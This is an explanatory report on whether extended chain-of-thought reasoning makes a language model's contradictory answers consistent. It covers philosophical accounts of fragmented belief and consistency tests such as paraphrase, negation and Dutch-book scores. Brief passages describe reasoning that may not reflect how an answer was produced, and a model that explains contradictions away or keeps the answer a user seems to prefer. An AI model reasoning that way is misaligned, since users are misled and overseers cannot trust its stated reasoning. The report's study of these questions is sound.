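# Whether extended chain-of-thought reasoning reconciles a language model's inconsistent beliefs

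## What a model's beliefs, framings and reasoning are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes give incompatible answers to the same question when it is worded in two ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, two such questions 200 times each. The model answered No 198 times when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It also answered No 126 times when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The first answer is right and the second is wrong, because the river is north of the equator and the salt flat is south of it.

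The model was prompted to think step by step, so each answer came with reasoning. On the first question, it identified each site's hemisphere and drew the correct conclusion. On the second, it named the same two countries but argued that places so far apart are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each argument looks passable by itself, but they use different standards for what counts as "south of".

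Newer models write much more reasoning than this before they answer, sometimes thousands of words. A model could use that reasoning to work out what it would answer to the reversed question, identify the contradiction, resolve it on good grounds and keep to the result elsewhere. Together, these four steps make up reconciliation. Experiments can test whether longer reasoning produces it, but interpreting them requires an account of what a model's beliefs are and when two of them conflict.

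### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training on text sets the numbers inside it, called weights, which normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Given some text, the function calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Close to zero, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Because the choice is random, 200 attempts at the same question can produce 126 answers of one kind and 74 of another.

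The context is all the text available to the model while it answers, including the user's question, any instructions from the developer, earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the model has written so far. A new conversation uses the same weights, which hold what the model learned in training, but starts with a fresh context. No text carries over from the first conversation unless the product copies some in, as the memory features of some chatbots do. Without such a feature, a model that has answered the question about the river has no record of its answer when it gets the reversed question in a new conversation, so it can match the earlier answer only by arriving at a compatible one independently.

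A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a question before it answers. Each token joins the context, so later steps can use any intermediate result the model has written. Users can get a short chain of thought by asking for one, as in the river example. Reasoning models, which Arcuschin and colleagues call thinking models, produce a long one without being asked because their developers trained them to. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a good result. The thinking budget is the amount of reasoning text a model may or must produce. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, the researchers set it at 1,024 tokens in one run and at the maximum of 64,000 in another. Like the answer, the chain of thought is model output, and it may not reflect what produced the answer.

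### What it means for a model to believe something

In this report, a model's belief about something is what its answers and choices, taken together, indicate it takes to be true or likely. A pattern across many answers is better evidence of a belief than any single answer, which may partly reflect chance or the wording of the question. This definition leaves open whether the model has inner experience.

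The case for defining belief this way comes from interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. We ascribe beliefs to one another in much the same way. If someone packs an umbrella and moves the picnic indoors, we say they believe it will rain, and this is justified because it helps us predict what else they will do.

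Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision. Many of the decisions came in matched framings, which are different ways of putting the same question or decision. For example, they might tell the model to act if the probability of disease exceeds one third, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins two points if the disease is present and loses one if it is absent. If the probability of disease is p, the bet's expected value is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is above one third. Treating a missed case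 as twice as bad as a false alarm gives the same cut-off, so anyone who maximises expected value should make the same decision in all three framings.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, z, underlies all 16 responses. For each kind of decision, the log-odds of acting equal α + β × (the log-odds of z), with β positive, so a higher z always makes action more likely. If a model's answers are consistent, a z inferred from some of them should predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. The number z is a belief in the working sense, and it can be measured fairly easily. In the best models, asking only for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

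It is less clear whether a belief belongs to the weights or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability repeatedly after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users deal with a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, which should not be identified with the abstract model. If he is right, two conversations that contradict each other are closer to two people disagreeing than to one person being inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder's result only partly fits this view, since answers given after one stretch of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another.

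Some sceptics reject talk of belief altogether. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions. If they are right, Gemini's "No" asserts nothing about a river, though they accept that such outputs seem meaningful and that people can learn truths from them. Lederman and Mahowald examine a related view, on which models are like photocopiers or printing presses and even their novel text inherits its meaning from what humans wrote. On that view, a model that contradicts itself is no more confused than a library in which two books disagree. Lederman and Mahowald defend the view up to a point, but think it has trouble with cases where a model makes up a name for something new. Shanahan (2022), in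 *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes the milder complaint that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human-like than they are.

More data will probably not settle whether language models have beliefs. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the wider dispute over what these systems' performance shows to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The working sense of belief can still be used despite this concession, and Chalmers does something similar when he speaks of "quasi-beliefs". A doctor whose screening tool reverses its advice when she rephrases the question has the same problem whether or not the tool has beliefs.

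Contradictory answers are a more awkward problem for interpretationists, because they explain behaviour by supposing that the system is rational. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss conditions that other philosophers have proposed for belief in language models. One is coherence, which requires the model's states to be consistent, or nearly consistent, with one another. Taken strictly, this condition would mean that a model with contradictory answers had no beliefs on the matter, and so nothing to reconcile. But people also contradict themselves, and we still attribute beliefs to them.

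### Lewis's street and railway

*Logic for Equivocators* (David Lewis, 1982) gives the best-known account of how a believer can be inconsistent and still make sense. Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true.

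In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, yet Lewis did not believe every statement. He explained that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and none contained all three beliefs. He never reasoned from a mixture of fragments, so the contradiction did not lead him to believe everything.

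Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the behaviour that would go with this. Asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. He acts as if he had an atlas with two maps, each sensible in itself, and used a different one depending on where he was. He doesn't give up or pick directions at random. Egan argues that a single map containing a contradiction would explain none of this, because it is hard to say how anyone would act on an impossible map.

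Lewis described the end of the episode: "Once the fragmentation was healed, straightway my beliefs changed." He came to think that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest. He had kept the belief that they were parallel but given up both compass directions, so his new beliefs matched neither of the old maps. He did not explain what brought the fragments together.

Robert Stalnaker, who developed the idea alongside Lewis, applied it to kinds of action as well as to places. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes a 1984 passage in which he describes a person who is in "two stable belief states" at once. The person doesn't waver between them but shows each in a different kind of situation. One of his examples, as Egan retells it, is a chess player who plays shrewdly while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people at the next board. A language model that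 states one probability and bets according to another would be split in a similar way.

Stalnaker also imagined a machine that takes in two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd, and another registers whether the second is. Together they hold enough information to determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine cannot use it until someone adds a third component that reads the other two. Two separate conversations with a language model are like the first two components. A chain of thought that wrote out both answers could, in principle, combine them as the third component does.

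Bringing beliefs together may still not be enough. Critics of fragmentation point to people who see that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, but who, with both facts in mind, still miss that the first entails the third. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* attributes such failures to the way a mind processes its beliefs, with no need for separate stores of belief. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, also doubts that reasoning in general consists of joining fragments.

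Egan warns that if a theorist may posit a new fragment for every situation, the theory fits any behaviour and so explains none of it. Giving Gemini a separate fragment for each word order of the river question, for example, would only restate its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect a simpler explanation, a leaning towards "No" or "Yes" on certain kinds of question, which would not be a belief about geography. Fragments are worth positing when they predict other behaviour. When Lewis was on Nassau Street, for instance, he would presumably have pointed the wrong way for Ottawa too.

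### Inconsistent, wrong or random

An inconsistency is a set of answers that cannot all be true, or a set of probabilities that cannot all belong to one probability distribution. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives a 70 per cent probability that the river is further south than the salt flat and a 60 per cent probability of the reverse, because the two add up to more than 100 per cent. Inconsistency is different from error and from random variation. The table compares four imaginary models with the real one.

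| Model | Is the river south of the salt flat? | Is the salt flat south of the river? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | No every time | Yes every time |
| Consistent and wrong | Yes every time | No every time |
| Inconsistent, with no randomness | No every time | No every time |
| Random | No half the time | No half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No 99% of the time | No 63% of the time |

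A consistent model can be less accurate than one that contradicts itself. On pairs of geography questions where exactly one answer is Yes, a model that always has the geography backwards is consistent but never right, while a model that always answers No contradicts itself but is right half the time. Making the second model consistent could make all of its answers right or all of them wrong, so reconciliation has to include resolving the conflict on good grounds.

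The random model also contradicts itself, in about half of all pairs of attempts. But it favours neither answer, so over many attempts its answers look like those of someone who considers both equally likely. Taking the majority answer over many attempts removes random scatter but leaves systematic contradictions in place, as with Gemini, whose majority answer is No to both questions. Arcuschin and colleagues have further evidence that such contradictions are not due to chance. They counted how often GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, systematically favoured one answer across a pair of reversed questions. More than tripling the temperature barely changed the rate, which was 13.1 per cent of pairs at a temperature of 0.3, 13.7 per cent at 0.7 and 12.7 per cent at 1.0.

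## The argument that reasoning should remove inconsistencies

Reasoning might remove contradictions that a majority vote leaves in place, since a model that writes before it answers can write about its other beliefs as well as the question in front of it. The argument that reasoning should remove inconsistencies has four premises:

1. While reasoning about a question, the model recalls the belief that conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give.
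2. It notices the conflict.
3. It settles the conflict on good grounds.
4. It keeps to the result in other contexts, including new conversations.

The conclusion depends on all four steps succeeding. A model that never recalls the other belief has nothing to compare its answer with. If it recalls the belief but misses the conflict, it will write down both. If it settles the conflict badly, it may end up consistently wrong, and if it settles the conflict well but does not keep to the result, it will contradict itself again in the next conversation. Small failure rates also compound. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). At 70 per cent each, the figure is 24 per cent.

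A model can also become consistent by becoming more accurate, without reconciling its beliefs. If Gemini had compared latitudes in both of its conversations about the river and the salt flat, it would have been right both times, and therefore consistent, without recalling its other answer. This only works for questions the model can get right every time.

Lewis's beliefs about Princeton show what each step requires. If each of his compass directions was right to within 20 degrees, the street and the railway differed by at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, so they could not be roughly parallel. To find the conflict, he had to recall all three beliefs together, because any two are compatible, and then work out that they clashed. To settle it, he needed further evidence, because giving up any one belief would have restored consistency. If he was right in the end that both run roughly northeast–southwest,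 giving up only one belief would have left him consistent but still mistaken. Finally, he had to use the new directions both on the street and on the train.

### Recalling the other belief

The argument that recalling beliefs helps remove inconsistencies comes from the study of human memory. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1983) uses a standard psychological model that divides memory into two parts. Short-term memory holds about six meaningful units, such as randomly chosen words, for less than half a minute unless the person rehearses them. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but the beliefs in it are nearly inert. People can compare beliefs or draw conclusions from them only when the beliefs are in short-term memory together. The psychologist W. J. McGuire had proposed that asking people to state logically related beliefs makes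 those beliefs more consistent, which he called the Socratic effect. Cherniak argues that any creature with this kind of memory must show a similar effect, because if it were no better at finding conflicts among the beliefs it was thinking about than among its other beliefs, it could not stay rational enough to count as having beliefs at all.

A language model's weights and context resemble the two parts of this memory, but only loosely, because the weights compute as well as store information. The context holds thousands of words that do not fade, so a long chain of thought has plenty of room for the conflicting belief.

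But something still has to prompt the model to recall the relevant belief. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. Cherniak suggests that they did not connect the two facts because they had filed the first under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory. He also describes a man who holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. The man knows that flames ignite petrol, but he does not recall this because he is looking for a source of light.

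In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) explain such lapses by separating the information someone has from the purposes for which they can readily use it. A phone book sorted by name contains the same listings as one sorted by number, but only the one sorted by number lets a reader quickly find whose number 545-3899 is. Similarly, when their character Jack is asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot say.

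Jack could get round this by running through the names of people he knows and asking himself where each one lives, until he reached Beatrice Ogden. This replaces one hard question with many easy ones, and a long chain of thought could do the same. A model asked whether the river is south of the salt flat could also ask itself the reversed question, but nothing in the original question prompts it to do so. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a model that starts reasoning from one framing may well recall only the beliefs that the framing favours.

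### Noticing the conflict

Noticing a conflict between two beliefs can seem almost automatic once both are in mind. Cherniak imagines someone who proves that *a* = *b* at one stage of a long derivation and *b* = *c* at another, and later wonders whether *a* = *c*. His uncertainty is easy to understand if he is not thinking of both results. If he had both in mind and still could not see that *a* = *c*, we would usually suspect that he was insincere or had misunderstood the question.

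When the inference is harder, a model could have all the relevant beliefs in its context and still fail to work out that they conflict. Schwarz describes a bad chess player who takes both the rules and the positions of the pieces into account and still chooses the worse of two moves. The rules and positions together determine which move is better, so the player is missing only the calculation.

It could also miss a conflict by comparing beliefs only in pairs. Suppose someone believes that Ann is in Paris today, that Ben is in Paris today, and that Ann and Ben are never in the same city. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. Lewis's beliefs have the same structure. Checking every group of three would catch both conflicts but would miss those that arise only when four or more beliefs, or even the whole set, are considered together.

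### What it would cost to check everything

A truth table can detect any inconsistency in a set of beliefs built from basic propositions. It has a row for every combination of true and false for those propositions, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. Each extra proposition doubles the number of rows, so *n* propositions need 2ⁿ rows.

Cherniak used the example of a very fast computer in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, and *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak 1988) gives the arithmetic. The computer checks one row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second. In 20 billion years (about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds), then an estimate of the age of the universe, it would check about 1.8 × 10⁴¹ rows. The table for 138 logically independent propositions, meaning that the truth of some never settles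 the truth of another, has 2¹³⁸ or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows. The computer would be just over halfway through.

His conclusion is right, but the article gives the time light takes to cross the proton as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds, which is about nine times too long. The error doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses the correct number of crossings per second. Replacing 20 billion years with the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit by only one proposition, from 138 to 137.

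Comparing the same 138 propositions in pairs takes 138 × 137 / 2 = 9,453 checks. An ordinary computer program can do this easily, but a model that has to write out each comparison, at 100 tokens a pair, would need about 945,000 tokens. That is nearly 15 times the largest thinking budget that Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their budget of 64,000 tokens would cover every pair among 36 beliefs. People have far more beliefs than that. Cherniak's rough estimate for everything in a human mind, including memories and skills, is about three million items, which make some 4.5 trillion pairs.

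Other methods often finish much sooner than truth tables. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, all known methods for this kind of problem need a brute-force search that grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem. Cook and Reckhow, in *On the Lengths of Proofs in the Propositional Calculus*, explain that a general method with only polynomial growth exists if and only if P = NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. For statements that use "all" and "some", Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine in every case whether one statement follows from others.

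A reasoner could try to avoid checking for conflicts by storing a single probability distribution and reading every answer off it, since those answers could never conflict. But a full distribution over 138 yes-or-no propositions has 2^138 entries, one for each row of the truth table. The reasoner can shrink it by assuming that most propositions have little to do with one another, but then loses any connection those assumptions leave out.

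None of this excuses Gemini's contradiction, which involves two short answers and takes one step to find. The difficulty of achieving full consistency rules out only a very strong version of the argument, which claims that enough reasoning would make all of a model's beliefs consistent.

### Settling it on good grounds

Reasoning can help settle a conflict by bringing in evidence that neither answer used. A model that detected its contradiction about the river could look for the two latitudes and check which is further south. It could also find a mistake in one of its arguments, such as a change in what "south of" means.

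Noticing that two beliefs conflict does not show which one should go. In *Opening for a summer student*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a planned program that would look for tensions in people's opinions. A user might agree that society would have to act if there were a scientific consensus on climate change, and also agree that the so-called consensus only reflects scientists' liberal beliefs and so requires no action. The program would point out the tension and ask whether the user wanted to change either view. Aaronson adds that even choosing which statements are in tension is not neutral.

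A reasoning model has to make this choice itself, and it may choose badly. It could keep whichever answer it gave first, keep the one the user seems to prefer, or explain the conflict away. Gemini's argument was that places so far apart are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Accepting this would make both of its No answers true and remove the contradiction, but one of them would still be wrong by the ordinary meaning of the words. Better reasoning may help a model find good repairs, but it probably also helps it find excuses like this one.

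### Keeping to the result

When a person resolves a conflict between their beliefs, they normally store the result in long-term memory, where it can affect what they do later. A model's result stays in the context, where it can affect later answers in the same conversation, but a new conversation normally starts without it.

The resolution could still hold across conversations if the model can reach it again each time. If the same evidence settles the question however it is phrased, a model that reasons well should keep reaching the same answer. But in every conversation it has to recall the conflicting beliefs, notice the conflict and resolve it again. A framing that kept the model from recalling one of those beliefs the first time can do so again, and a resolution that depended on a lucky line of thought may not recur.

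### Why some separation is useful

Cherniak thinks that some separation between bodies of belief is necessary, whereas the argument so far has treated it as a defect that reasoning should repair. Nobody can search their whole memory before each decision, and searching a random part of it would rarely turn up anything useful. People therefore need to keep related beliefs together and search only the groups that look relevant. He concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality," because people who search this way are less likely to notice conflicts between groups.

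Cherniak does not defend every way of separating beliefs into groups. With too many small groups, a mind becomes a set of unrelated fragments. With a few large groups and little exchange between them, it starts to resemble a split personality. The groups can also be the wrong ones, if they separate beliefs that a person often needs to combine. Cherniak's argument shows that a reasoner with limited time needs some grouping of this kind, but not that people have the best one, and still less that language models do.

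Keeping beliefs in separate groups may also limit the damage from mistakes. In his 1988 article Cherniak compares this separation to fault-tolerant software, because an error in one group does not spread easily to the rest. This is a reason for caution about reconciliation, because if a model settles a conflict in favour of the wrong belief and applies it everywhere, an error that affected one framing will affect all of them.

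In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo build limited access into their theory of rational choice. They represent one state of mind by a family of probability assignments, each tied to a particular kind of choice. They require a local form of coherence, under which obvious logical facts become available in batches as the agent's attention shifts. A finite reasoner could meet this standard, but could not meet the far stronger standard of consistency among all its beliefs.

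### Which conflicts are worth settling

The most reasonable version of the argument is therefore that a model should aim for local consistency, by looking for conflicts that affect its current task and looking harder when more is at stake. Suppose a doctor will order a test if the probability of kidney disease exceeds one third. If a model gives a probability of 45 per cent under one framing and 60 per cent under another, it is inconsistent, but both answers lead to the same decision. If it gives 25 and 45 per cent, the decision depends on the framing, and the conflict is worth some computation. More generally, a check is worthwhile if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the benefit of the change, outweighs the computation it takes.

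A model cannot identify which conflicts matter without first looking for them. Cherniak discusses this problem for enquiry in general, quoting Kant's view that it is absurd to demand proof that an enquiry will be useful before starting it. Cherniak agrees that there can be no guarantee, but replies that any agent must choose its enquiries better than chance, or it would waste its time on useless ones. A model can also answer the reversed question, which takes little compute and is likely to expose a relevant conflict. Procedures that query a model repeatedly to enforce consistency go further but use more compute.

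Some inconsistency may even be reasonable. Anyone who says that at least some of their beliefs are false is almost certainly right, yet adding this belief to the others means they cannot all be true. Cherniak points out that the size of the set matters. Saying this about two beliefs while still holding both would be absurd, but saying it about a lifetime's beliefs is sensible, because that set very probably contains a contradiction already. By the same reasoning, if a model outputs that some of its beliefs are probably false, there is nothing to reconcile until the false ones are identified.

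### What each premise predicts

Each premise leads to different predictions, so experiments can find out where reconciliation breaks down.

| Premise | If it holds | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the other belief | Its reasoning brings up the reversed question or another framing without a prompt | Adding its other answer to the context helps much more than extra thinking |
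| It notices the conflict | It points out contradictions among beliefs in its context, including those that need three beliefs | It restates the conflicting beliefs and carries on, or catches only conflicting pairs |
| It settles the conflict on good grounds | Its new answers are right more often than the ones they replace | Whichever answer came first tends to survive, right or wrong |
| It keeps to the result | It gives the settled answer to a different framing in a new conversation | The old contradiction returns in a new conversation |

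These tests need to record which answer the model gives under each framing, as well as count contradictions. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard, and a second witness who does the reverse. They would list the information each witness can use in each kind of situation, which captures a difference that calling both witnesses confused would miss. The kinds of situation must be broad enough to show a pattern. Making a similar list for a model before and after reasoning would show whether its answers had become consistent or the contradiction had only moved to other framings.

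Researchers also need to separate reconciliation from accuracy, since a model that gets more answers right will contradict itself less often whether or not it recalls its related beliefs. Questions that reasoning cannot answer with certainty, such as forecasts, help separate the two. A model cannot work out who will win next year's election, but if it reconciles its beliefs, the probabilities it gives the candidates should be consistent across different framings of the question.

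## How inconsistency between answers is measured

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the right answers. If a model gives one candidate a 60 per cent chance of winning an election and her only rival a 50 per cent chance, the two numbers cannot both be right, whoever wins. Such tests also work on events that haven't happened yet. Each test uses a set of questions whose answers constrain one another, and the main tests differ in the constraint they use.

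| Test | Example | A consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" and "Is Leeds going to get rain tomorrow?" | gives the same answer |
| Reversed order | "Will Leeds be wet or dry?" and "Will Leeds be dry or wet?" | picks the same option |
| Negation | "Will it rain?" and "Will it not rain?" | gives probabilities that add up to 100 per cent |
| Probability axioms | "Will it rain?" and "Will it rain and be windy?" | does not give the second a higher probability |
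| Stated probability and choice | It puts rain at 60 per cent, then gets the offer of a bet that wins £1 if it rains and loses £1 if not | recommends the bet, if only the expected winnings matter |

### Changing the question

The simplest test is to reword a question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Accuracy usually changed little between wordings, but the share of questions that a model got right in one wording and wrong in another reached more than 23 per cent. Accuracy can stay steady because the changes cancel out. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and rewording makes it get ten of those wrong and ten others right, its accuracy is still 80 per cent although 20 answers have changed. The models often got at least one wording right, which suggests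 that they had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it for other wordings.

Some rewrites keep a sentence's meaning but change its logical form, as when "every square is a rectangle" becomes "anything that is not a rectangle is not a square". *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on rewrites of this kind, along with negations, double negations and changes from the active to the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly but was only 60.3 per cent consistent across their rewrites. Most models handled the change to the passive voice best, so a test that varies only the style of a sentence can make a model look more consistent than it is.

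Very small tests can mislead too. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent model families gave the same verdict on 90 to 100 per cent of paraphrased moral scenarios. But the test had only ten pairs, so one changed verdict moved a score by ten points.

Reversing the order can mean swapping the answer options or swapping the things compared. A consistent model gives the same answer when the options are swapped, so this test can reveal a model that favours whichever option comes first. Swapping the river and the salt flat in the question changes the right answer from No to Yes, which can reveal a model that favours No.

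Negating a claim takes more care, because other parts of the prompt that refer to it may also have to change. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) is about models that simulate people revising an opinion after seeing what their peers think. If one prompt shows a peer who gives a claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, the prompt about the opposite claim has to show the same peer giving it 30 per cent, with the evidence unchanged.

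Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran negation tests on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning switched off. They used 160 texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. For each text and label, they asked whether the label applied and, separately, whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. When they took the model's answers from the probabilities of the first token, it answered No to both questions in 196 pairs. When they asked it to write its probabilities as numbers, it favoured No on both in 10 pairs and Yes on both in 47. The model and the questions were the same, so part of the inconsistency came from how the researchers obtained the answers.

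Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave pairs of probabilities whose sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and estimated that its random variation alone would produce a gap of only 0.013.

### Dutch books

Comparing answers in pairs misses some conflicts, such as the one among the three beliefs about Ann and Ben. A method from the philosophy of probability can check any number of answers together by treating each probability as the price of a bet.

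Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it will not. A bettor who relies on these probabilities should be willing to pay £0.60 for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes and £0.50 for a ticket worth £1 if it fails. The two tickets cost £1.10 together and exactly one of them pays out £1, so the bettor loses £0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would sell both tickets for £0.90 and have to pay out £1, again losing £0.10.

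The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and sets out two theorems behind it. Anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. With some restrictions on the bets, nobody whose prices obey the axioms is open to one. Philosophers dispute whether this makes it irrational to break the axioms, since a person can refuse to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and guarantee them a profit. These objections matter less for testing models, because nobody places the bets and the guaranteed loss is used only to measure how inconsistent the probabilities are.

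Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a score, which is the largest profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee with a total stake of 1:

score = max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, *b*ᵢ is the stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. In the bill example, the best strategy is to sell the model half of each ticket. This brings in £0.55 and costs £0.50, so the score is 0.05. The score also equals the size of the smallest change that would make the probabilities consistent, which here is lowering each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

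Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns, for 100 pairs of stock and date. For each pair, they asked 14 questions about the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges or in some combination of them. They asked each question in a separate conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities given in separate conversations often break the axioms of probability, even though stronger models are mostly consistent within a single dialogue.

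In one set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for "one or the other". The first two add up to only 0.7833, so buying a third of a ticket on each and selling a third of a ticket on "one or the other" guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

The average inconsistency score ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Chance explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five runs. Its score rose when the user made irrelevant remarks, such as mentioning that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. It rose most when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent.

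An earlier measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compare a model that gives an event and its negation 0.5 and 0.6 with one that gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss 1 by 0.1. But a probability of 0.01 for the negation implies 0.99 for the event, or odds of 99 to 1, while 0.89 implies odds of only about 8 to 1. If *p* and *q* are the two probabilities, their score is

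−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

which is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. The first pair scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so that small variations between runs do not make a model fail.

They apply the same idea to ten checks, some of which involve conditional probabilities. If a model gives a party a 50 per cent chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of raising taxes if it wins, the model should give a 40 per cent chance that the party wins and raises taxes. The result depends on which questions the researchers choose. Adding events to Andrews and Sarkar's set can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a score of zero shows only that the answers to those questions are consistent with each other.

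### One number behind sixteen answers

Comparing stated probabilities with choices is harder, because a choice depends on the stakes as well as on the belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore specify the stakes in most of their prompts. Of the 16 prompts for each case, three ask how likely something is, and the other 13 ask for a decision. One decision prompt doesn't specify the stakes, for example asking only whether to screen a patient. The other 12 present four sets of stakes in each of the three matched framings (threshold, error costs and bet).

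A bet that wins *r* points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth accepting when the probability of disease is above 1/(*r* + 1). For the 2:1 bet described earlier, this threshold is 33.3 per cent. If one of three patients is ill, for example, betting on all three wins 2 points once and loses 1 point twice, which breaks even. The penalties for errors balance at the same probability, since screening all three patients causes two false alarms with a penalty of 1 each, and screening none misses one case with a penalty of 2. Smolin and Wilder also used odds of 4:1, 9:1 and 19:1, which give thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

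Smolin and Wilder infer a hidden number, *z*, for each case. A model's stated probabilities scatter around *z*, so *z* is on the scale of a probability. They give the log-odds of acting as α + β × (the log-odds of *z*), where β measures how sharply a model switches from not acting to acting as *z* rises. The model's effective threshold is the value of *z* at which it acts half the time, and the log-odds of that value are −α/β. For instance, with β = 3 and a threshold of one third, a model would act 11 per cent of the time when *z* is 20 per cent and 89 per cent when *z* is 50 per cent.

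Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from the answers to the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases well and explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. In a harder test, they fitted the statistical model to two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but got much worse for the others.

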